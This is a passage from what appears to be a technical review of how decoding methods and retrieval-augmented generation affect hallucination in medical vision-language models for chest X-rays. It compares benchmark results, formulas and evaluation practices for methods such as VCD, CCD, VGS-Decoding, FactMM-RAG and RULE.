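| LLaVA-Med | VQA-RAD | 53.64 | −5.93 | −6.30 | −4.59 | +4.11 |
| LLaVA-Med | MIMIC-Diff-VQA | 35.39 | −2.06 | +0.29 | −5.25 | +4.47 |
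| CheXagent | VQA-RAD | 49.24 | −1.46 | −1.69 | −1.57 | +0.86 |
| CheXagent | MIMIC-Diff-VQA | 57.79 | −4.37 | −2.77 | −5.04 | +0.12 |
| MedGemma | VQA-RAD | 56.32 | −1.87 | +7.06 | +1.95 | +8.16 |
| MedGemma | MIMIC-Diff-VQA | 43.16 | +0.45 | +5.39 | +2.24 | +9.12 |

VCD lowered the score in five of the six comparisons, OPERA in four and DoLa in three. Changes of a point or two on VQA-RAD could be due to chance, but the losses on MIMIC-Diff-VQA are less likely to be, because that test is much larger. DoLa raised MedGemma's score on both tests, so general methods do not always fail on medical images.

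Some of OPERA's losses may come from the scoring. With LLaVA-Med on MIMIC-Diff-VQA, its recall on open questions fell from 28.0% to 21.2%, while its accuracy on closed questions fell by only 2.4 points. Recall doesn't penalize extra words, so it favours long answers, and OPERA's beam search can produce shorter ones.

### What MedHEval found

*MedHEval*, the benchmark by Chang and colleagues, sorts 15,976 questions by the cause of the errors they test for: misreading the image, lacking medical knowledge, or ignoring the patient's history. The researchers tested seven decoding methods on two versions of LLaVA-Med. Four were VCD, DoLa, OPERA and AvisC. The other three were M3ID, which strengthens the influence of the image on each token; PAI, which increases attention to the image; and DAMRO, which corrects uneven attention among the image tokens.

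The table covers errors in reading chest X-rays. Accuracy is based on 5,587 closed questions, and the other columns are based on 490 generated reports, in which CheXbert identified the findings. "False" is the percentage of reported findings that are absent from the reference reports, and "recall" is the percentage of reference findings that the model reported.

| Method | LLaVA-Med: accuracy | False | Recall | LLaVA-Med 1.5: accuracy | False | Recall |
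|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8 | 20.9 | 25.2 | 68.4 | 19.7 | 13.3 |
| VCD | 69.7 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 67.2 | 21.1 | 14.0 |
| DoLa | 72.3 | 24.3 | 29.0 | 71.4 | 23.9 | 6.3 |
| OPERA | 73.2 | 16.4 | 27.6 | 74.2 | 21.0 | 19.1 |
| AvisC | 71.2 | 22.2 | 31.3 | 66.5 | 19.2 | 11.8 |
| M3ID | 69.1 | 20.7 | 22.9 | 66.7 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| DAMRO | 70.0 | 19.3 | 31.2 | 65.4 | 18.3 | 14.9 |
| PAI | 72.6 | 27.3 | 29.5 | 73.1 | 24.1 | 7.8 |

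Accuracy on closed (yes-or-no) questions poorly predicted performance on reports. OPERA, PAI and DoLa improved both models' accuracy on closed questions, but PAI and DoLa also increased false findings in reports. Only DAMRO reduced false findings and raised recall on both models, but it lowered LLaVA-Med 1.5's accuracy on closed questions by three points.

PAI's problem would not have shown up in the usual report scores. With LLaVA-Med 1.5, PAI raised RadGraph F1 from 4.96 to 9.09 and CheXbert F1 from 18.44 to 23.13, even though the reports contained a larger share of false findings and missed more of the true ones. This may be because correct statements about normal anatomy or the absence of disease also raise both scores.

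The methods helped less with the other two causes of error. On closed questions that require medical knowledge, only OPERA helped both models. On open questions of this kind, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated hallucination from 0 (none) to 5. DoLa and PAI improved both models' ratings slightly, with PAI lowering LLaVA-Med's from 1.92 to 1.76, but M3ID worsened LLaVA-Med 1.5's from 1.76 to 2.11. On questions about the patient's history, all seven methods lowered LLaVA-Med's accuracy, and only OPERA, PAI and DoLa helped LLaVA-Med 1.5, by small amounts. One would expect this, because the methods mostly adjust how a model uses the image, and the image doesn't contain the missing knowledge.

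### Why the studies disagree

Kolli et al. and Chang et al. both found that VCD does little good on LLaVA-Med, but their results for OPERA conflict. In Kolli et al.'s test, OPERA lowered accuracy on VQA-RAD's closed questions from 68.9% to 61.7%. In one of Chang et al.'s MedHEval tests, OPERA raised accuracy by 0.6 points on LLaVA-Med and 1.5 points on LLaVA-Med 1.5, using questions that GPT-4 adapted from VQA-RAD and a similar collection, SLAKE. Differences in model version, prompt or how software read the answers could each explain the conflict. OPERA combines an attention penalty with beam search, and neither study tested beam search alone, so the effect of the penalty itself is unknown.

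Small test sets also make the results harder to interpret. *Anatomical Region-Guided Contrastive Decoding* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that VCD raised the score of a medical version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision from 47.24 to 48.43 on questions from MIMIC-CXR, while OPERA raised it to 50.00. The percentages are consistent with a test of 254 questions, 63 open and 191 closed, so the gains would be only three and seven answers. When the model had been trained further on this kind of question, OPERA gained the equivalent of 14 open answers but lost 8 closed ones, and the overall score still rose.

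Lu, Dukre and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Anatomy-guided Spatial-Temporal Decoding for Annotation-Free Hallucination Mitigation in Medical VLMs*, also found mostly small changes. On LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, another medical VLM, VCD raised overall scores by 0.1 to 1.1 points on questions from SLAKE and MIMIC-CXR. The effects of DoLa and OPERA ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 2.2. Two of these researchers also worked on VGS-Decoding, which reported much worse results for VCD on LLaVA-Med.

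### VGS-Decoding: a gentler correction

Like VCD, VGS-Decoding compares predictions from the real image and a noisy copy. It gives each token $w$ a visual grounding score,

$$\text{VGS}(w)=\frac{p(w)-p'(w)}{p(w)+p'(w)},$$

where $p$ is the token's probability with the real image and $p'$ its probability with the noisy one. The score lies between −1 and 1, and is positive if noise makes the token less likely. The method then multiplies each probability by a factor that depends on the score,

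$$p_{\text{new}}(w)\propto p(w)\cdot\max\big(1+\alpha\,\text{VGS}(w),\;0.01\big),$$

and selects the token with the highest result. The default for $\alpha$ is 1.

Suppose the model gives "edema" a probability of 0.5 and "effusion" 0.4, and noise changes these to 0.6 and 0.1. The score of "effusion" is $(0.4-0.1)/(0.4+0.1)=0.6$, so its probability is multiplied by 1.6 and becomes 0.64. The score of "edema" is $-0.1/1.1\approx-0.09$, so its probability falls to about 0.45 and the model now writes "effusion" instead.

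With $\alpha=1$, the factor simplifies to $2p/(p+p')$, while VCD's corresponding factor is $p/p'$. Both depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so they favour the same tokens, but VGS makes smaller corrections. VCD would multiply the probability of "effusion" by 4, whereas VGS can at most double any probability. This limit also makes it hard for a very unlikely token to be chosen, even without a plausibility constraint.

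VGS therefore goes wrong in the same cases as VCD, but less severely. In the earlier example of a faint nodule, VCD reduced the probability of the correct word from 45% to 33%, and VGS would reduce it to 39%.

VGS improved every model on both tests, by 0.12 to 9.12 points. The smallest gain was for CheXagent on MIMIC-Diff-VQA, where greedy decoding already did comparatively well. The 4.11-point gain for LLaVA-Med on VQA-RAD was statistically significant (p = 0.025).

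The experiments don't show whether the new formula or the new noise was responsible. VCD adds noise in many small steps, while VGS adds a mix of Gaussian and Poisson noise at a fixed level. Kolli and colleagues list a "VCD-style" version among their component tests, but its scores match standard VCD's, so it probably didn't combine VCD's formula with the new noise. Testing that combination would separate the two effects.

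Another possible explanation for MedGemma's large gains is that VGS and DoLa both corrected the same problem, such as a bias towards one answer. On VQA-RAD's closed questions, VGS raised its accuracy from 61.8% to 73.6%, and DoLa, a very different method that doesn't use a noisy image, raised it to 72.5%. The results don't include the rate of yes answers or a constant shift as a control, which would help to test this explanation.

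### Clinical Contrastive Decoding: adding a disease classifier

Zhang and colleagues' Clinical Contrastive Decoding (CCD) adds a separate model that estimates the probability of each of fourteen findings from the X-ray. By default, this model is a DenseNet, an image classifier that cannot write reports. CCD uses these probabilities in two ways.

**Labels in the prompt.** CCD takes the findings with a probability above 50% and adds them to the prompt as an instruction to pay attention to them. At each step the VLM makes one prediction with the original prompt, $z^{o}$, and one with the labels added, $z^{c}$. CCD converts both to log-probabilities, $\tilde z^{o}$ and $\tilde z^{c}$, and mixes them:

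$$z^{\text{SCD}}=(1-\alpha)\,\tilde z^{o}+\alpha\,\tilde z^{c}.$$

The default $\alpha$ is 0.5, which gives the two predictions equal weight. If "effusion" has a probability of 20% without the labels and 60% with them, the mixture gives $\sqrt{0.2\times0.6}\approx35\%$ before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. This step moves the model's prediction part of the way towards the one made with the labels, so despite its name, it does not subtract a weakened prediction as VCD does.

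**Adjusting the words for findings.** CCD also turns the classifier's probability $s$ for a finding into log-odds and limits the result:

$$b=\text{clip}\!\left(\ln\frac{s}{1-s},\,-\ln\gamma,\;\ln\gamma\right).$$

With the default $\gamma=10$, $b$ stays between −2.3 and 2.3. CCD adds it to the scores of the tokens for that finding, then mixes the result with the scores from the first stage:

$$z^{\text{ECD}}=z^{\text{SCD}}+b,\qquad z^{\text{CCD}}=(1-\beta)\,z^{\text{SCD}}+\beta\,z^{\text{ECD}}.$$

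If no other setting, such as a repetition penalty, changes the scores, this is the same as $z^{\text{SCD}}+\beta b$. The default $\beta$ is 0.5, so a classifier probability of 90% adds $0.5\ln 9\approx1.1$ to the word's score and triples its odds relative to words without an adjustment. A probability of 2% has log-odds of −3.9, which the limit raises to −2.3, so the word's odds fall by a factor of about 3.2.

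The adjustment applies to individual words, so a low probability for pneumothorax makes the word "pneumothorax" less likely both in "there is a pneumothorax" and in "no pneumothorax". The second stage could therefore remove some correct statements that a finding is absent, along with false findings.

### CCD's results depend on the score

Zhang and colleagues tested CCD mainly on MAIRA-2, Microsoft's radiology model. The table shows the results on the findings sections of the MIMIC-CXR test set. VISTA is a general method that strengthens visual information inside the model and draws on the model's early layers.

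| Decoding | BLEU-4 | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1, 5 labels | CheXbert F1, 14 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.61 | 16.23 | 16.14 | 10.57 |
| VCD | 2.02 | 15.90 | 19.17 | 15.47 |
| OPERA | 1.77 | 16.06 | 16.25 | 11.82 |
| Attn-Lens | 1.68 | 16.37 | 16.74 | 10.98 |
| VISTA | 0.80 | 6.43 | 26.28 | 15.82 |
| CCD | 2.10 | 19.01 | 27.05 | 16.02 |

CCD had the best result on all four scores, but the ranking of the other methods depends on the score, so a paper could present VCD or VISTA as a success or a failure by choosing which one to report. On the fourteen-label score, VCD achieved 90% of CCD's improvement without using a classifier, but its RadGraph F1 was slightly lower than that of greedy decoding. VISTA came close to CCD on both CheXbert scores but had by far the lowest RadGraph F1.

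None of these scores counts false findings separately, and putting disease labels into the prompt is meant to help the model miss fewer findings. CCD's reports agreed better with the radiologists' reports, but the results don't show that they contained fewer hallucinated findings.

On IU-Xray, CCD raised MAIRA-2's RadGraph F1 from 16.52 to 21.12. The gain was much smaller on CheXpert Plus, from 14.27 to 14.89, but that test had only 72 cases. Zhang and colleagues compared several values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on the MIMIC-CXR test itself, and their defaults gave the best RadGraph F1, so the MIMIC-CXR result is probably a little optimistic.

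### A weak starting point

MAIRA-2 scored unusually low without CCD. Zhang and colleagues report a five-label CheXbert F1 of 16.14 for it, compared with 58.21 for LLaVA-Rad and 59.46 for Libra, two other radiology models. They nevertheless describe MAIRA-2 as the best open-source model on a public leaderboard.

MAIRA-2 probably scored low because it was missing input. Its developers built it to use the clinical sections of the request and earlier reports, but Zhang and colleagues gave it a single frontal image and no clinical text. That makes the comparison between decoding methods fair, but it understates what MAIRA-2 can do. Missing input may not fully explain the low scores, because Libra is designed to compare an X-ray with an earlier one and still scored well with a single image. A prompt unlike those in MAIRA-2's training could also have lowered its scores.

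CCD helped the stronger models much less on these labels. On MIMIC-CXR, the five-label score rose by 0.01 for LLaVA-Rad and 0.56 for Libra, compared with 10.91 for MAIRA-2 and 16.52 for LLaVA-Med. The 67% improvement that Zhang and colleagues highlight for MAIRA-2 is large partly because the model started from a low score.

### How much of the gain is the classifier's knowledge?

The pattern across models suggests that CCD's benefit comes mostly from the classifier's predictions. The classifier predicts the same fourteen findings that CheXbert labels, so it can help most when a model identifies those findings poorly.

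Zhang and colleagues tested the classifier's contribution by replacing its output with random values.

| MAIRA-2 on MIMIC-CXR | Greedy | CCD with random values | CCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 49.56 | 51.57 | 51.62 |
| RadGraph F1 | 16.23 | 16.51 | 19.01 |
| CheXbert F1, 5 labels | 16.14 | 16.46 | 27.05 |
| CheXbert F1, 14 labels | 10.57 | 10.29 | 16.02 |

Random values produced only a tenth of the gain in RadGraph F1 and 3% of the gain in five-label CheXbert F1, so these improvements depend almost entirely on the classifier's information. But random values produced nearly all of the gain in BERTScore. The added prompt or the mixing evidently changed the wording in a way that raised this score, whether or not the labels were correct.

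Zhang and colleagues take the test as evidence that CCD is safe when the classifier is wrong, because no score fell much. That is reassuring only if the scores would fall when the model reports more false findings. Random labels can steer the model toward diseases the patient may not have, and the researchers did not count the resulting false findings.

Another experiment tested how much the mixing adds by setting $\alpha$ to 1, which removes the original prediction, so the first stage only puts the classifier's labels into the prompt. With the second-stage adjustment still included, MAIRA-2 reached a RadGraph F1 of 18.45, a gain 80% as large as that of full CCD. Its five-label CheXbert F1 was 33.54, higher than the 27.05 it had with the default setting. With the usual mixing but no second-stage adjustment, RadGraph F1 was 18.78 and five-label CheXbert F1 was 21.02. Most of the improvement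 in RadGraph F1 thus seems to come from adding the classifier's labels to the prompt, which would not require a new decoding method.

CCD's result with LLaVA-Rad on IU-Xray doesn't fit this account. RadGraph F1 rose from 22.42 to 31.73, but CheXbert scores rose by less than half a point. The RadGraph gain must come from content that CheXbert's labels don't capture, perhaps descriptions of normal anatomy.

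A comparison with the classifier's own accuracy is missing and would be useful. If the classifier's labels agreed with the reference reports better than CCD's reports did, the VLM would be losing information the classifier had given it. A hospital might still want CCD, because a report contains more than the classifier's fourteen labels. But CCD's quality depends on the classifier, and CCD is limited to what the classifier covers. On a set of 78,124 questions, CCD raised LLaVA-Med's overall recall from 26.2% to 29.1% but slightly lowered it for questions about the location and type of a finding, which the classifier does not predict.

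CCD takes about 1.45 times as long as greedy decoding. Replacing the DenseNet with MedSigLIP, a newer medical image model from Google, raised RadGraph F1 a little further, to 19.32.

### Med-VCD: strong results with unexplained figures

*Med-VCD* (Mahdavi, Khodakaramimaghsoud et al., 2025) aims to get the benefit of VCD without running the model a second time. At each step, it keeps the 80% of tokens that matter most for the model's attention or are most closely linked to the image. It also reduces attention to tokens that attract too much of it. For the contrast, it hides half of the image tokens and sends the rest directly to the layer that computes logits. It then subtracts the result as VCD does, with $\alpha=0.3$.

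Med-VCD's shortcut makes its contrast hard to interpret. VCD's weaker prediction shows what the model would write with little information from the image. The weaker prediction in Med-VCD skips the layers that combine the image with the question and the text so far, so it may not represent the language prior at all.

LLaVA-Med 1.5's reported accuracy rose from 75.5% to 90.6% on questions from IU-Xray, from 75.8% to 83.0% on those from MIMIC-CXR, and from 68.4% to 76.6% on MedHEval's chest X-ray questions. In its reports, the share of false findings fell from 19.7% to 17.1%, while recall rose from 13.3% to 20.4%. No method in *MedHEval* improved all of the last three measures for this model.

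The figures for rival methods on these MedHEval tests are identical to those that Chang and colleagues published, so Mahdavi and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the methods again. If so, the comparison calls for caution, because any difference in prompts or software between the two studies would affect only Med-VCD's score.

The results of the component tests are also hard to explain. LLaVA-Med 1.5's reports had a RaTEScore of 39.5 without Med-VCD and 40.8 with it, but about 31 when the researchers removed any one component of Med-VCD. Every incomplete version scored far below the unmodified model, and by almost the same amount.

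The timings also don't support the claim that Med-VCD avoids VCD's extra computing time. LLaVA-Med took 494 seconds to answer the chest X-ray questions with normal decoding, 904 with VCD and 936 with Med-VCD.

### Hiding one region instead of the whole image

Two other methods change one part of the image instead of adding noise to all of it. Liang and colleagues argue that an untargeted correction is unreliable on complex medical images. In their example, a model mistook the wires of a heart monitor for a PICC line, a thin tube that leads into a large vein. Radiology reports often mention PICC lines but rarely mention the wires, so the language prior favours the wrong answer.

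Their method, ARCD, needs an outline of the relevant region from an expert or a segmentation model, which is software that marks structures in an image. It makes one prediction with extra attention to the region and another with the region almost removed, then combines them:

$$s_w=\gamma\ln p_{\text{region}}(w)+(1-\gamma)\ln p_{\text{hidden}}(w).$$

With $\gamma=1.5$, this is VCD's formula with $\alpha=0.5$. On the MIMIC-CXR questions, ARCD raised the medical Phi model's score from 47.2 to 50.8. It raised the score of a version further trained on such questions from 69.3 to 78.0. Like CCD, ARCD gives the model extra information, in this case about where to look.

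CAST, by Lu and colleagues, finds the region automatically. The model first drafts an answer with greedy decoding. Software proposes up to 16 regions, and CAST blurs or greys out each one and measures how much less likely the draft becomes. It selects the region with the largest effect, after a penalty for size, and uses that region for a contrast like ARCD's. It also subtracts half of the previous step's scores to suppress words that were already likely before the latest token.

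On MIMIC-CXR questions, CAST raised LLaVA-Med's score from 46.0 to 51.6 and HuatuoGPT-Vision's from 54.5 to 58.4. Its most striking result, a rise from 50.0 to 59.3 for the Phi model on SLAKE, is not a fair comparison. The 50.0 matches the score in Liang and colleagues' paper and weights open and closed questions equally. The 59.3 implies that about 61% of the questions were open, so the two scores appear to come from different sets of questions.

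CAST could also reinforce a mistake. If the draft calls monitor wires a PICC line, the region that most supports the draft is the one with the wires, so the contrast strengthens the evidence the model has already misread. Lu and colleagues did not report how often this happens.

### Why noise that hides a dog may not hide a nodule

Researchers offer different explanations for why general decoding methods transfer poorly to radiology. Kolli and colleagues suggest that because answers are short and use exact terms, a strong correction can easily replace the right word. Zhang and colleagues mention greyscale images, scarce data and models trained for a single task. These explanations are plausible, but neither group tested them separately.

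Size may also matter. A dog often fills much of a photograph and has a distinct outline, so heavy noise probably destroys a lot of visual evidence and lowers the score for "dog". A nodule may be a few millimetres across and only slightly brighter than the lung around it. Noise easily hides the nodule from a human reader, but that does not help VCD if the image encoder hardly registered it in the clean image.

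The closest evidence comes from Lu and colleagues' comparison of image regions. SLAKE's boxes covered 39% of the image on average, while the regions CAST chose covered 7%. With SLAKE's boxes, HuatuoGPT-Vision's accuracy on closed questions dropped noticeably when a box covered more than 40% of the image. In one case, a box over the whole right lung led ARCD to miss a catheter, which CAST detected with a smaller region around its tip. Hiding a large area removes much besides the finding, so the contrast reflects everything hidden. But questions with large boxes may also be harder for other reasons, and the experiment did not involve noise.

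Noise might also resemble disease. Grain over a clear lung could look like a faint, widespread opacity and make the word "opacity" more likely. VCD would then subtract that increase and make the model less likely to report a real opacity. With a different model or type of noise, the shift could go the other way and produce false findings. This is conjecture, but it could help explain why VCD's effect varies so much.

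Researchers could test both ideas on X-rays in which radiologists have outlined the findings. They would add noise to the images and measure how far the score of the true finding falls compared with the scores of plausible false ones, separately for small and large findings. Chen and colleagues measured this kind of change for objects in photographs. The medical papers discussed here evaluate the final answers and reports instead.

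## How does a model use reports retrieved from similar cases?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds reports from similar cases to the model's prompt without changing how the model chooses the next token. These reports describe other patients, so they may not match the new X-ray. *Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation* (2025) argues that better search cannot remove this mismatch.

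### From the X-ray to the prompt

Suppose a hospital has a collection of old X-rays with their reports. A text encoder first converts each report into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its content. When a new X-ray arrives, the system does the following:

1. An image encoder converts the X-ray into an embedding of the same length.
2. The system compares this embedding with every stored one and ranks the reports by similarity.
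3. It keeps the $k$ most similar reports.
4. It puts them in the prompt, together with the X-ray and the question or instruction.
5. The VLM generates its answer or report one token at a time, as usual.

The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|},$$

which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With only two numbers per embedding, suppose the X-ray is at (0.8, 0.6). A report of a small effusion at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96, a report of an enlarged heart at (1, 0) has 0.80, and a normal report at (0, 1) has 0.60. With $k=2$, the prompt includes the first two reports.

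Systems differ in what they compare the X-ray with. RULE, MMed-RAG and HeteroRAG compare it directly with the stored reports. Visual RAG compares it with the stored images and takes the reports for the closest ones. FactMM-RAG represents each stored image and its report by a single embedding.

The wording of the prompt also matters. *RULE* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) labels the retrieved text "a reference report" in its prompt and instructs the model to answer "based on the image and report". Nothing in the prompt indicates that the report is from another patient, so a model could reasonably treat it as a description of the image. Visual RAG's prompt instead labels each retrieved case as a "similar image and its report".

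### Training the retriever

An image encoder and a text encoder that were trained separately would produce unrelated embeddings. Contrastive training brings matching images and reports close together. It takes $N$ X-rays with their own reports and computes the similarity $S_{i,j}$ between every image $i$ and every report $j$. The loss for the images is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{img}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{e^{S_{i,i}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{S_{i,j}}}.$$

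The fraction is the probability of picking the right report for image $i$ if similarities are treated as logits. A second loss does the same from reports to images, and training minimizes the average of the two. If there are only two reports, and an X-ray has a similarity of 0.6 to its own and 0.4 to the other, the probability of the right match is 55%. If training moves the similarities to 0.9 and 0.1, the probability rises to 69% and the loss falls from 0.60 to 0.37.

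This training treats every other patient's report as a wrong match, even one that describes the same disease. If two patients have a left-sided effusion, the loss pushes the first patient's X-ray away from the second patient's report, even though a search should find that report. The retriever can also reduce its loss by using features unrelated to disease. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) reports that similarity between medical images depends more on anatomy and how the image was taken than on whether disease is present.

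Researchers often evaluate a retriever by recall@5, the percentage of X-rays whose own report is among the five reports ranked most similar. *HeteroRAG* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares several retrievers on a test set of 2,000 radiology images. For each rival system, the researchers trained BiomedCLIP, a biomedical image and text encoder, on that system's data.

| Retriever | Radiology pairs in its training data | Recall@5 |
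|---|---|---|
| CLIP (general-purpose) | – | 6.5% |
| BiomedCLIP without further training | – | 30.2% |
| RULE and MMed-RAG | about 4,000 | 31.8% |
| FactMM-RAG | about 125,000 | 44.3% |
| HeteroRAG | 1.1 million | 79.4% |

Retrievers trained on more data had better recall, but HeteroRAG's developers also drew the test images at random from the same pool as its training images. This gave it an advantage over the other retrievers, which were trained on a narrower range of sources. The MMed-RAG paper reports a recall@5 of 71.8% for its own retriever, more than twice the figure here, so the result depends heavily on the test set.

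Recall@5 also measures whether the retriever ranks an image's own report in its top five results. A hospital would never need this, because a new patient's report does not exist yet. The retriever must instead find reports from other patients with the same findings.

### Matching on clinical facts

FactMM-RAG trains its retriever to find reports from other patients whose findings are similar to those in a given X-ray. To choose training examples, Sun and colleagues first look for reports with the same diagnostic label, then use RadGraph to measure how many clinical entities and relations two reports share. They count pairs above a similarity threshold as matches and train on the two closest reports for each X-ray.

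Raising the threshold for matching reports improved results at first, because the matched reports had more in common. Beyond a certain point, raising it excluded many useful pairs and did not improve results further. A RadGraph threshold alone worked about as well as one combined with diagnostic labels.

FactMM-RAG adds only the most similar report to the prompt. Sun and colleagues also trained the VLM, a version of LLaVA, to write reports with a retrieved report in its input. The table shows results on 1,624 cases from MIMIC-CXR. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 100, and CheXbert F1 is based on five labels. The first two score columns are for the retrieved report, scored as if it were the answer, and the last two are for the report the VLM wrote with it in the prompt. Med-MARVEL uses the same encoder as FactMM-RAG but was trained only to match each X-ray with its own report.

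| Retriever | Retrieved: CheXbert F1 | Retrieved: RadGraph F1 | Generated: CheXbert F1 | Generated: RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 49.6 | 23.4 |
| CLIP | 34.1 | 16.0 | 50.7 | 24.1 |
| CXR-CLIP | 51.6 | 21.5 | 50.1 | 24.3 |
| Med-MARVEL | 55.0 | 21.2 | 53.7 | 23.7 |
| FactMM-RAG | 60.5 | 24.9 | 60.2 | 25.7 |
| Closest report in the collection | 99.2 | 42.9 | 97.2 | 52.3 |

Sun and colleagues report that FactMM-RAG outscored other retrievers by up to 6.5 points in CheXbert F1 and 2 points in RadGraph F1, both measured against Med-MARVEL. Its RadGraph F1 lead over CXR-CLIP, which scored higher than Med-MARVEL on that metric, was 1.4 points. On 1,000 reports from CheXpert, which it was not trained on, FactMM-RAG led Med-MARVEL by 2.1 points in CheXbert F1 and tied with it in RadGraph F1.

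Using the report FactMM-RAG retrieved from another patient, unchanged, would have given a CheXbert F1 of 60.5, slightly above the 60.2 that the VLM achieved with both that report and the X-ray. On these five labels, nearly all of FactMM-RAG's benefit therefore came from better search. The VLM contributed more when the search was poor. The reports CLIP retrieved scored only 34.1, but the VLM trained with them reached 50.7, about the same as without retrieval. It had probably learned to give those reports little weight.

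The last row uses the training report that best matches the patient's real report, which a system in use would not have. Even this best match had a RadGraph F1 of only 42.9, so no other patient's report came close to describing the case fully, and the VLM has to supply the rest from the X-ray.

In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the radiologist described small effusions on both sides of the chest. FactMM-RAG's report mentions only the left one, while Med-MARVEL's mentions both. CheXbert labels an effusion as present in all three reports, so FactMM-RAG gets full credit despite omitting the right one.

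### How many reports should the prompt include?

Retrieving too few reports may leave relevant information out of the prompt, while retrieving too many adds cases that have little to do with the patient. RULE uses a statistical test that bounds the error rate to choose a single number of reports, $k$, for a whole collection.

For each candidate $k$, RULE runs the model on $n$ validation questions and measures the share of wrong answers, $\hat R_k$. A low share could be luck, so RULE tests whether the true error rate might still be above a chosen limit $\alpha$. If $\hat R_k$ is below $\alpha$, one bound on the p-value is

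$$p_k=e^{-n\,h(\hat R_k,\alpha)},\qquad h(a,b)=a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

RULE computes a second bound from the binomial distribution and accepts $k$ if the smaller of the two bounds is at most $\delta/m$. Here $m$ is the number of candidate values of $k$, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. Dividing by $m$ corrects for testing several values at once.

Suppose the limit is 20%, $\delta$ is 5%, and RULE tests five values of $k$ on 1,000 questions. RULE then accepts a value of $k$ only if its p-value is at most 0.01. If the model gets 15% of answers wrong with three reports, the p-value is below 0.001 and RULE accepts $k=3$. If it gets 18% wrong with five reports, the p-value is about 0.16. The observed error rate is below the limit, but not by enough to rule out chance, so RULE rejects $k=5$.

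If $\Lambda$ is the set of accepted values and $R_k$ the true error rate, the guarantee is

$$P\Big(\max_{k\in\Lambda}R_k\le\alpha\Big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

In the example, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted value of $k$ has a true error rate of at most 20%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that such methods work however good or bad the underlying model is. A poor model fails the test for every $k$, and then there is no guarantee.

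The guarantee requires the validation cases to be independent and to come from the same population as the new ones. A hospital with different scanners or sicker patients would have to repeat the test on its own data. Independence is doubtful for question sets like RULE's, which averages more than four questions per image on IU-Xray. A model that misreads an image may answer several questions about it wrongly, so 1,000 questions provide less evidence than 1,000 separate patients would.

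The guarantee also covers only the average error rate, not the rate for any particular patient or group, and it counts a missed finding the same as an invented one. It applies only to the model as tested, so RULE would have to repeat the test after any further training.

MMed-RAG instead chooses the number of reports separately for each image. Xia and colleagues noticed that similarity scores often fall sharply after a certain point in the ranking. If $S_i$ is the score of the $i$-th report, they compute

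$$u_i=\ln\frac{S_i}{S_{i+1}}$$

and cut the list after report $i$ when $u_i$ exceeds a fixed threshold. For scores of 0.82, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.61, the log ratios are 0.025, 0.013 and 0.259. With a threshold of 0.1, the first three reports stay and the fourth drops out.

This rule depends only on relative drops, so it would keep reports with scores of 0.31, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.29 even though every match is poor. It also never removes the first report. *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (2026) describes a system that can abstain from drafting text when confidence is low and also checks citations to the retrieved evidence.

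MMed-RAG also covers eye and pathology images. A classifier identifies the type of each image with 99.83% accuracy and sends the image to a retriever trained for that type. This routing makes little difference in a system that only handles chest X-rays.

### Ranking the reports again

Some systems retrieve cases by similarity and then reorder them. *MOTOR* (Shaaban, Saleem and colleagues, 2025) does this without training the VLM that answers the question. It uses MAIRA-2 to describe the abnormalities in each image and draw boxes around them. It then retrieves ten cases and ranks them by how well their reports fit the question and how closely their abnormalities match those in the new X-ray, in both description and appearance. It adds the five highest-ranked reports to the prompt.

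The collection had only 40 images for each of 14 classes. On one set of questions from MIMIC-CXR, LLaVA-Med's accuracy was 47.8% without retrieval, 51.8% with ordinary retrieval and 56.3% with MOTOR. On another set, it was 48.4% without retrieval, 47.3% with ordinary retrieval and 60.4% with MOTOR. A model can benefit from retrieved reports without extra training if the selection is good enough. But MOTOR also puts MAIRA-2's description of the new X-ray into the prompt, so part of the gain may come from a second model's reading of the image. A radiologist judged about 74% of a sample of these descriptions to be accurate.

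MCRAG, from *Making Medical Vision-Language Models Think Causally* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), ranks reports with a graph of medical relationships. A VLM drafts the graph from pairs of images and reports, linking image features to findings and findings to diagnoses. People then review each link and remove those that are clinically implausible or lack statistical support. For a retrieved report $R$ that mentions a finding $F$ and a diagnosis $D$, the score is

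$$\text{Score}(R)=(1-\alpha)\ln\big[p(F\mid I)\,p(D\mid F)\big]+\alpha\,\text{sim}(I,R),$$

where $I$ in the first term stands for features of the image and $\alpha$ is now the weight of ordinary similarity.

Suppose an X-ray shows an opacity. One report describes consolidation due to pneumonia. Its similarity is 0.78, and its probabilities are 0.6 for the finding and 0.5 for the diagnosis. Another report describes a nodule due to cancer. Its similarity is 0.82, and its probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3. With $\alpha=0.5$, the scores are −0.21 and −1.34, so the pneumonia report ranks first even though the cancer report is more similar. Logarithms of probabilities vary much more than similarities do, so the graph largely determines the order. In this example, the cancer report would rank first only if $\alpha$ were above 0.98.

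MCRAG's graph could help exclude reports that merely look relevant, but it depends on the VLM to identify the features in the image correctly. If the model mistakes a blood vessel for a nodule, the score will favour reports about nodules. The formula also disadvantages rare diagnoses because their probabilities are low. Yang and colleagues call the graph causal, but its arrows run from image to finding to diagnosis. That is the order in which a radiologist reasons, whereas in the body the disease causes the appearance. The researchers acknowledge that a VLM may not represent causal structure reliably and that the method needs extra model queries.

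### Teaching the model when to trust the reports

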